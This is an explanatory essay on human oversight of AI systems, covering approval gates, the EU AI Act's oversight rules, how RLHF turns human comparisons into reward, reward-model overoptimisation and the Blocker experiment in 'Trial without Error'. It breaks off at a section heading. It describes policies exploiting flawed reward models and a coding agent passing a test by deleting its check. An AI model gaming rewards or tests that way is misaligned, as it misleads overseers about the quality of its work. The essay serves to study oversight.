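# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI systems: people as oracles and gatekeepers, and the limits of both roles

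## What a human in the loop does

A human in the loop is a person whose judgement an AI system depends on, during training or in use. Companies and regulators often present this arrangement as a safeguard against machine error. The phrase covers several different jobs, and a person can do one without doing the others.

For example, people do two of these jobs for a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands on a computer. During training, a person sees a request (say, to fix a failing test) with two answers from the model, and picks the better one. The developers collect many such choices and adjust the model so that it produces more answers like the preferred ones. Later, the finished agent is working on a company's software and proposes a command that would delete a directory of old files. The program halts and shows the command to the engineer who set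 the task. The directory is deleted only if the engineer approves; otherwise, the agent has to continue some other way.

### Two roles, sometimes one person

The person in the training session fills the **oracle role**. An oracle supplies a judgement, such as a label, a comparison, a rating or an answer, which the system learns from or uses. Most of this happens in training, but an agent that stops mid-task to ask which of two designs the user prefers is also consulting an oracle. The engineer fills the **gatekeeper role**: a person must permit a proposed action, or can block it, before it takes effect. "Overseer" covers anyone in either role, "evaluator" means a person in the oracle role, and "reviewer" means a person in the gatekeeper role. (Both words have older, unrelated uses in AI safety, where an "oracle AI" is a system that only answers questions and the "gatekeeper" of the AI-box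 thought experiment is a person who decides whether to release a confined AI.)

Mistakes in the two roles do different damage. A bad comparison shifts the model's behaviour very slightly, but does so wherever the model is used, while a bad approval affects a single action, immediately and perhaps permanently.

The same person can be both gatekeeper and oracle, even with the same keystroke. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Pressing the Tab key lets the edit into the file. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, writing for Cursor, describe how the company also trains the model on which suggestions users accept and reject, and releases new versions frequently throughout the day. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a later post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes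 extending the approach to Composer, a more capable coding model. Cursor gives versions of Composer to real users and uses their responses to train it.

Some of those acceptances may not reflect careful judgement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents which ask their users for approval blur the line between user and overseer. The user must try to finish a job while also checking the agent's accuracy, judging whether each step is safe and foreseeing what might follow from it. An evaluator whose only task is to compare two answers is not under the same pressure to finish the code, so a developer who pools the two kinds of judgement is mixing rather different evidence.

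### Reward, true quality and two kinds of mistake

A **policy** is the rule an AI system uses to choose its outputs or actions. In the coding agent, the policy is the trained language model, which produces the next step from the request and the work so far. **Reward** is a number that scores what the policy does, and training changes the policy to increase its reward. When the score comes from people, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an output, and use its predictions as the reward.

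**True quality** is how good an output or action is by the standard people would apply with full information and enough time. Evaluators rarely have either. Someone with a few minutes to compare two long pieces of code will judge what is easy to see, such as whether the explanation is clear and the tests pass. These signs are usually a decent guide, or training on human judgements would not work, but they can miss less visible flaws. For example, one piece of code might make a failing test pass by removing the check inside it. A hurried evaluator may see this as the neater solution and pick it, which raises the reward while lowering true quality.

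That is a **false approval**, the acceptance of an output or action that is wrong or harmful. The engineer makes the same mistake by approving a deletion without noticing that the command names the wrong directory. The opposite mistake in the gatekeeper role is a **wrong veto**, the refusal of an action that would have been good. The engineer would make this mistake by blocking a safe and useful deletion because the command looked alarming. Wrong vetoes are harder to count. People may notice a false approval when something breaks, but a refused command never runs, so nobody finds out what it would have done.

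### In, on and out of the loop

Gatekeepers have different degrees of control over a system. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sets out three categories that came from the debate over robotic weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both on its own, but an operator supervises it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it can do both without human input.

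The same division applies to the coding agent. When the engineer is in the loop, the agent runs each command only after the engineer approves it. When the engineer is on the loop, the agent runs commands without waiting, but the engineer watches and can halt it. When the engineer is out of the loop, the agent writes and releases its changes with nobody watching.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define a person's role by what happens if the person does nothing. When a person is in the loop, the process produces no effective decision without their contribution. When a person is on the loop, the process runs by default, and the person can prevent or change its result. Baum and Laux apply this test to a well-known scale of automation from research on human operators. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless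 the human objects within a limited time. On the scale, this is one more increase in machine authority, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in kind.

That seems right, and the difference is largest when attention lapses. If the engineer walks away, a level 5 agent stalls because it needs approval to act, while a level 6 agent finishes the task, well or badly, because it acts unless someone objects. The engineer is a gatekeeper at both levels, since they can block an action before it takes effect.

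A single product can combine several kinds of oversight. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change (in the loop) and picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it (on the loop). Its emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, but the driver may be able to adjust the braking sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux count as a third, anticipatory way of being on the loop. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent is a list of commands it may run without asking. Baum and Laux also recognise oversight after the fact, in which somebody reads the logs each week and corrects the system's future behaviour, though by then the logged decisions have already taken effect. Readers therefore learn very little from the claim that a product "has a human in the loop" unless they know which decision it refers to.

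### Where the phrase came from

Mitchell and colleagues trace the current use of "human in the loop" to three traditions. In aviation, the human must prevent unintended harm; in weapons policy, the human must authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human's interactions serve as training material. The user of a modern agent now has all three roles.

The loop was originally a literal control circuit. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) finds one of the earliest drawings of it in work by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues on supervisory control, the remote supervision of machines that partly control themselves. Information runs from a machine's sensors to a controller, and instructions run back to its motors. Sheridan's diagram extends that circuit to a human operator, who can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine. Writers on aviation then used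 the word more loosely. When Endsley and Kiris wrote in 1995 about the poor performance of people "out of the loop", they mainly meant people who had lost track of what an automated system was doing. Being in the loop in this sense means being informed, as when a colleague keeps someone "in the loop" about a project. It doesn't imply that the person is expected to act.

Weapons policy was concerned with authority to use force. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched its own terms to those of a US Defense Department directive, in which an on-the-loop weapon is a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". The directive's broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covers weapons with and without that supervision, so the terms do not match exactly even within weapons policy. Machine learning added another role, that of an annotator who repeatedly labels examples that a learning system selects because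 its predictions for them are the least certain.

Wilson and colleagues think the "human in the loop" metaphor now does more harm than good. They accept that training on human feedback is a loop, because the feedback returns to the model and changes it, but they deny that this kind of loop is designed to provide oversight. They see no loop at all in a deployed system that makes decisions about people, because the outcome is not routinely fed back to the source of the information. In their view, saying that such a system has a human in the loop mainly makes it sound safe, which they call "humanwashing", after greenwashing. They advise asking whether the person is there for training or for live decisions and, if for live decisions, what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it.

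This is good advice, and it separates the oracle from the gatekeeper fairly clearly. But Wilson and colleagues go too far when they add that systems that keep learning from people are far from being deployed in consequential settings. Cursor already trains on its users' reactions to live suggestions, and some of the code those users accept is presumably used in such settings.

### What the rules ask of overseers

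A person can be in the loop without overseeing the system. In 2012, Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as "fully autonomous" because the supervision was so limited. Baum and Laux argue that someone who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without real judgement, is a necessary part of the process but not an overseer in their stricter sense. They reserve that word for people whom an organisation has systematically prepared, and who can monitor the system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks.

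Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and they measure its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. They do not expect one person to do all of this. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report on one patient, while a developer, who is better placed to notice recurring errors, might watch for declining accuracy across many patients. A compliance officer might have the power to order retraining.

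European law contains both the weak idea and the strong one. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Wilson and colleagues worry that a decision with any human involvement escapes its protections, however little the person contributes. Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for more. It covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes remote biometric identification, and requires that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

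- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

In Baum and Laux's terms, this mostly describes a switch. Remote biometric identification also gets a gate. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 14 requires that overseers have the means to catch errors, but does not specify how many they must catch. That is easier to check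 than a required number would be, but much weaker.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026, set them to start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

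Newer guidance, which has no legal force, addresses agents specifically. It is a consensus document that followed an international scientific exchange on AI safety, hosted by Singapore in May 2026, and it had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its premise is that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which organisations should match to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Approval checkpoints are one option, and others include live monitoring, batch review and oversight assisted by other AI systems. Developers should build agents that can pause and request human input, and should relax approval requirements only when the agent's record justifies it. People should also be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent and reverse its actions at any point, using controls the agent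 cannot tamper with.

Letting an agent earn its autonomy is an attractive idea that depends heavily on the quality of the agent's record. A thousand approvals are evidence that the agent is reliable if the reviewer was reading carefully, but very little evidence if the reviewer had stopped reading, and the log can look the same in both cases.

The value of either role therefore depends on three things. The first is the burden it adds in people's labour, wrong vetoes and latency, which is the time a system waits for a judgement. The second is how accurately people compare answers or review actions, especially when the flaw is hard to see. The third is how that accuracy changes under optimisation against the overseer, which happens when developers train or select a system on whatever people accept, including their mistakes.

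## How human judgements become a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for training a model on evaluators' judgements. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that it arose as a way to solve problems that are hard to specify. For example, nobody has a formula for a good summary of a long email thread, but most people who have read the thread can say which of two summaries is better.

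### The training loop

Developers begin with a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because they have trained it to imitate answers that people wrote. The method then runs in five steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to each of many requests.
2. Evaluators compare answers to the same request and pick the better one.
3. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices. It is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the predicted reward.
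4. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
5. Evaluators compare answers from the changed policy, and developers update the reward model with the new comparisons.

When the coding agent learns to fix failing tests, an evaluator looks at its fixes in step 2. In step 4, the reward model uses what it learned from the comparisons to score thousands of new fixes that nobody looks at.

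Evaluators compare answers instead of scoring each one out of ten because one person might give a seven to an answer that another would give a five. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

### From comparisons to scores

Step 3 has to turn a pile of choices into numbers, and developers usually do this with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

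P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the evaluator has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A gap of 1 implies about a 73% chance that the evaluator prefers the higher-scoring answer, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Adding ten points to every answer's score would change none of the predictions about the evaluator's preferences, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

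To fit the reward model, developers penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the evaluator's choice. If it scores A one point above B, it gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. The penalty is then −log(0.73), or 0.31, if the evaluator picks A, and −log(0.27), or 1.31, if the evaluator picks B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the total penalty over all the comparisons.

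The formula treats disagreement between people as random variation around a single standard of quality. If 73% of evaluators firmly want short answers and the rest firmly want long ones, the reward model will fit the same one-point gap as if everyone mildly preferred short answers. The formula also implies that people almost never err when the gap is large, which overestimates their reliability. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, however obvious the right choice.

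### Training against the scores

In step 4, the policy could simply maximise the predicted reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise is:

average predicted reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's behaviour has shifted from the starting model's. For each answer the new policy writes, its probability under the new policy is divided by its probability under the starting model, and the natural logarithm is taken. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the new policy's answers. For example, an answer whose probability has risen from 1% to 20% contributes log(20), or about 3. Developers choose β, the amount of reward deducted per unit of divergence. At β = 0.1, the policy loses 0.3 points of reward each time it gives that answer.

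The choice of β strongly affects how often the policy gives each answer. In theory, the best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1. At β = 1, the policy favours the higher-reward answer by about 2.7 to 1, the same odds at which evaluators prefer it. At β = 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. The policy then almost never gives the other answer, even though about a quarter of evaluators would have chosen it, and if the reward model ranks the two answers wrongly, the policy almost always gives the worse one.

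The penalty exists because the reward model learned from answers that resembled the starting model's, and its scores are less trustworthy on answers unlike those. However, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) note in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that the penalty also restricts the policy's search for better answers.

### Why a model stands in for the person

A person could in principle score every answer in step 4, but people are slow and their time costs money. If a training run needs scores for a million answers and an evaluator spends four seconds on each, which is very fast for anything longer than a sentence, the scoring takes about 1,100 hours of work. Even with many evaluators, the delay is a problem because each update to the policy has to wait for the scores.

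Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, faced this problem with simulated robots and Atari games, where an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. The contractors could also call the clips equally good or say they could not compare them. They took three to five seconds on average to respond. While they worked, the agent kept practising against the current reward model without waiting for their answers.

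The robot tasks took 700 human comparisons each and the Atari games took 5,500. Evaluators gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The robots nearly matched agents trained on the tasks' true reward. Results on the games were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent that learned from people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent that learned from people beat one trained the same way on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

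They put the computing cost of one Atari run at about $25 and the labour at about $36, and concluded that further savings on labels would soon bring diminishing returns. That was reasonable for non-experts watching two-second clips, but not for a doctor checking medical advice, an example that *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses to explain why good labels are still slow and expensive.

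Christiano and colleagues also tested what happens without step 5, by collecting every comparison at the start. In the table tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same sequence of shots in extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early comparisons. Once the agent's behaviour changed, the reward model scored situations that no evaluator had judged.

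### Who supplies the judgements now

RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but it is now only one part of training. Lambert divides the work that follows a model's initial training into three kinds. Developers first train the model to imitate example answers. They then use RLHF and related methods, which mostly affect style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, for instance by running tests on code. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

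The comparisons come from several sources. Paid evaluators still supply some, and products such as Cursor's code editor collect reactions from their users. Another language model can also make the comparisons, which developers call AI feedback. This changes the training target but leaves the rest of the loop the same. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that the reward then reflects one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots and biases about language.

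AI judges are cheap and fast, but they can be easily persuaded to change their answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked language models to pick the better of two responses, then told them that the other one was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with clean data, the median model switched its choice in 91% of trials. Mistakes in automated labels can also go unnoticed. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback, a popular set of AI-written ratings, had a scoring bug that someone found only by manual inspection, months after release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

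### Choosing what to ask

When each label costs money, developers want to spend their budget on the comparisons that improve the reward model most. **Active querying** means choosing which cases to send to the evaluator instead of picking them at random.

A common way to choose which pairs of answers people should label is to train several reward models on the same data and look for pairs on which they disagree. Suppose three models estimate the chance that an evaluator will prefer answer A. If they give 90%, 90% and 90%, the developers will probably learn little from a label. The same is true if all three give 50%, since they agree that the choice is a toss-up. If they give 10%, 50% and 90%, at least one of them is badly wrong, and a label will help to show which. Christiano and colleagues used three reward models this way. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and sent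 people those with the most disagreement. On some tasks this did worse than random selection. They called it a crude approximation to the ideal of asking the question with the highest expected value of information.

Developers can choose which annotators to ask as well as which comparisons to show them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes methods that consider both how informative a comparison is and how reliable each annotator is. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses active learning to generate comparison data for language models, on the grounds that human annotation is expensive, especially in expert fields.

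Reported savings in labels vary widely. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, ran comparisons as a Swiss-system tournament, as in chess, and chose pairings that were likely to yield the most information. This clearly beat their other methods when labels were scarce. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used fewer than 20,000 labels to match what ordinary RLHF achieved with 200,000. They extrapolate that their method with a million labels would match ordinary RLHF with a billion. Active querying doesn't explain all of the gain, because their method also updated the reward model and the policy continually as labels arrived.

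The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used simulated evaluators who always preferred the option with the higher reward. When the researchers switched to labels from real crowdworkers, active querying did no better than random selection for any method they tested, and no method predicted the crowdworkers' choices well. This may be partly because the researchers had designed their own method for a single annotator.

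Another likely reason is that simulated evaluators, unlike people, answer hard questions as reliably as easy ones. Wu tested how much errors on hard questions matter by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 30% of a training set. The reward model kept most of what it had learned when the swapped pairs were the clearest ones, but lost nearly all of it when they were the closest calls. Close calls probably overlap with the cases where reward models disagree, so active querying may send people many of the questions on which their mistakes do the most damage.

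### Where the reward model breaks

Even when developers choose the comparisons well, the reward model copies the evaluators' judgement imperfectly, and training rewards the policy for outputs that the model scores too highly. Predicted reward can then keep rising while true quality falls, which researchers call **overoptimisation**. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

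Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. The experiment needed far too many labels to use human evaluators, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised against a small reward model and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

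They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, as in step 4. The other was **best-of-n selection**, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, but it still changes which answers come out, so it has a KL divergence too, equal to log(n) − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues defined the distance from the starting model, d, as the square root of the KL divergence. They found that true quality, measured as the gain over the starting model, followed these curves:

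Best-of-n: true quality = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: true quality = d × (α − β × log(d))

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is unrelated to the penalty in the training objective. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held at n = 60,000.

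A worked example shows the shape. Let α = 1 and β = 0.3 for best-of-n selection, and let predicted reward rise steadily at 1.2 points per unit of distance. (These constants are invented, but Gao and colleagues did find that predicted reward rose roughly in proportion to distance.)

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Predicted reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.76 |
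| 43 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.16 |

True quality peaks at α²/(4β), or 0.83 here, when d = α/(2β), or 1.67. Choosing from 60,000 answers instead of 43 loses four-fifths of the improvement in true quality, but a developer who saw only the predicted reward would think it was nearly twice as good.

Two things go wrong in this example. First, any high score is partly luck, because picking the top-scoring answer also favours answers that the reward model has overrated. If the model's errors vary as much as true quality does and both follow a bell curve, only half of each predicted gain is real. That explains a gap like the one between 1.2 and 1, but not a fall in true quality, since half of a growing gain still grows. Second, Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Longer answers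 may have been better throughout that data, for example, so the model keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

One of Gao and colleagues' test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a small reward model picked "A sponge". With a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which it scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model rated far worse. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. Most people would prefer the sponge, but "true quality" in these experiments is itself the output of a model. The researchers say their set-up leaves out the gap between what evaluators choose and what people want, which a policy can also exploit.

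Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. The popular KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not lead to better answers at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from the starting model than best-of-n selection does for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

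### What later work has changed

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality and found that the overoptimisation curve from reinforcement learning fitted these methods well. Correcting for answer length did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

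Collecting new comparisons helps, up to a point. Gao and colleagues had predicted that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise final quality by β × d × log(k). Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared.

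Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) provide one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The largest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log(M), K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. When K is small, the policy cannot change enough to use all the information in the reward model. When K is larger than about log(M), allowing more divergence is useless or harmful because the comparisons cannot guide it. Developers should therefore increase K as they collect more comparisons, but only in proportion to log(M).

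This implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It fitted very well, and the pattern held when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, though, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or with full policy training.

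If human labels behave similarly, the thousandfold saving that Asghari and colleagues project is less dramatic than it sounds. Going from a million comparisons to a billion would raise the ceiling by about 22%, so any method that gained 22% more from a million labels could be described as saving 999 million labels.

Other researchers have tried to catch overoptimisation as it happens or to keep the reward model up to date. Miao and colleagues found that answers which exploit their reward model lie far from the starting model's answers in the reward model's internal representation, and they suggest stopping training when such outliers multiply. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, update the reward model during training without new human labels. The reward model scores the policy's latest answers, then learns from those that score clearly above or below its expected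 score for the request. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. The method saves labour, but it is hard to see how a reward model could correct a confident mistake by learning from its own scores.

Accuracy on such benchmarks may also be a poor guide to how well a reward model will work in training. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These models do better on validation tests than models that give only a score, but the advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once a policy trains against them.

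### The choice-blindness experiment

All of this work treats the evaluator's choice as a fixed fact about what that person prefers, an assumption psychologists have reasons to doubt. In a 2005 experiment, people were shown photographs of two faces and chose the one they found more attractive. The researchers then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

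Wu ran a version of the experiment on the kind of comparison that RLHF uses. Fifty people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies, each judged 20 pairs of AI responses. After half of the choices, Wu showed the participant one response on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a written justification. On four of those pages, the response was the one the participant had rejected. The pages showed neither the other response nor the original A and B labels.

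Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 trials (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). That interval is probably too narrow, since it appears to treat each person's four trials as independent. Of the 50 participants, 39 reported none of their four swaps. Nine of them described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so they may have suspected something without objecting at the time.

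The written justifications are more revealing than the headline figure. In 21% of the swapped trials, participants praised features of the response they had rejected. One had preferred an explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star", then defended the other response, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". In another 35%, however, the justification matched the response that the participant had originally chosen. These people seem to have had a real reason and remembered it, but did not read the new page carefully. Most of the remaining justifications were too vague to match with either response. (Language models did most of this sorting, with some manual checking.)

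The experiment gives good evidence that asking evaluators to confirm or explain a choice is a weak check on whether the system recorded it correctly. It does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, and Wu goes too far in treating an unnoticed swap as equivalent to a corrupted label. The swap came after the participant had chosen, when an ordinary annotation system would already have stored the choice correctly. Most systems also don't ask for written reasons, and many keep both responses on screen. Wu's more direct evidence about label quality is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when coin flips would have given 50%.

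Wu also swapped labels at random to measure how many wrong ones a reward model can absorb without anyone noticing. Swapping 16% of them halved the average gap between a small reward model's scores for preferred and rejected answers, while halving the gap in a larger model took 33%. Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual test, fell by less than one percentage point when a tenth of the labels were wrong. With half of the labels swapped, the comparisons contained no information, and using the small reward model to choose the best of 64 answers was no better than picking one at random. Its predicted rewards still rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from.

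## A human veto during training

RLHF evaluators judge what a policy has already produced. This works well for an email thread summary, which does no harm before someone reads it, but a robot that learns by trial and error can break something before anyone judges its behaviour. Preventing that takes a gatekeeper who sees each action before it happens. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues ran one of the clearest early tests of such a gatekeeper in *Trial without Error* (2017). They asked whether a reinforcement learning agent could master a task without a single catastrophic mistake, and how much of a person's time this would take.

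### Training a stand-in for the reviewer

Saunders and colleagues count an action as catastrophic if the overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A self-driving car may go too slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't meet this standard, because the agent learns to avoid an action only by trying it, or something similar, and getting a bad result.

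The researchers therefore placed a person between the agent and its environment:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The person lets it pass or substitutes a safe action. After a substitution, the agent receives a penalty instead of its usual reward.
3. The software records the situation, the proposed action and the person's decision.
4. Once there are enough records, the researchers train a classifier, called the Blocker, to predict which actions the person would block.
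5. The Blocker takes over from the person and goes on blocking and penalising for the rest of training.

Each veto protects the agent immediately and also serves as a label, so the person is both gatekeeper and oracle. Like a reward model, the Blocker stands in for a person who cannot keep up, and it is an early relative of the AI reviewers in current products. A reward model only influences what the policy learns, but the Blocker also decides which actions go ahead, so a single false approval can be enough to cause a catastrophe.

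For that reason, the researchers accepted many wrong vetoes to avoid false approvals. The Blocker scores each proposed action and blocks any that score above a threshold. The threshold can start very low, so the Blocker stops many harmless actions, and then rise until the agent has enough freedom to learn the task.

### Results on three Atari games

Losing an Atari game harms no one, so Saunders and colleagues labeled certain outcomes catastrophic. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level.

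A reviewer can avert all of these at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up, without any skill at the game. Many real accidents are harder to prevent. Even in Pong, an agent about to lose a point often made its decisive error hundreds of frames earlier, when a reviewer watching for imminent danger would have seen nothing wrong.

Two of the researchers acted as reviewers, watching a new agent for 4.5 hours with the game slowed down so they could react. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001, but that still amounts to about 1,000 deaths over ten million frames.

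The Pong Blocker also worked on agents other than the one it had learned from. It stopped every catastrophe, even with an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Developers who try several agents on one task would therefore need to run the human phase only once. However, the rule in Pong concerns the position of one paddle, and few real dangers are that easy to recognise.

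The method also requires an environment slow enough for a person to step in, such as a game run at reduced speed. Traffic can't be slowed down in this way. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that even safety drivers in self-driving cars can find it difficult to notice a problem and intervene in time.

### Why penalties did not suffice

Saunders and colleagues also tested a simpler scheme, which penalises catastrophes heavily and lets the agent learn to avoid them. After an initial period of human blocking, the comparison agent still received penalties for catastrophes, but nothing stopped it from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward the agent could earn in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one with no oversight, but the rate did not seem to be heading for zero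 in any of the games.

In Pong, the agent kept returning to the forbidden zone because it forgot that the zone was dangerous. Once an agent has learned to stay out, its new experience contains almost no examples of what happens there. Further training on this safe experience gradually erases what the network had learned about the danger. The agent then enters the zone again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it, but later forgets again.

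Saunders and colleagues checked this by counting how often an agent under the Blocker's protection still attempted a catastrophe. The attempts might have come from the agent's habit of choosing actions partly at random, or from the continued learning. The researchers switched each of these off in turn and measured the number of attempts per episode:

| How the agent chooses actions | Learning on | Learning off |
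|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the likeliest action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but stopping the learning helped. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker avoids this problem because its training has finished by the time it takes over.

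The evidence for forgetting is weaker outside Pong. In Space Invaders, the training software capped all rewards and penalties at the same size, so the researchers could not make the penalty for a catastrophe larger than what an agent might gain in the rest of the game. The cap alone might explain why the penalties failed there.

### The cost of a reviewer's time

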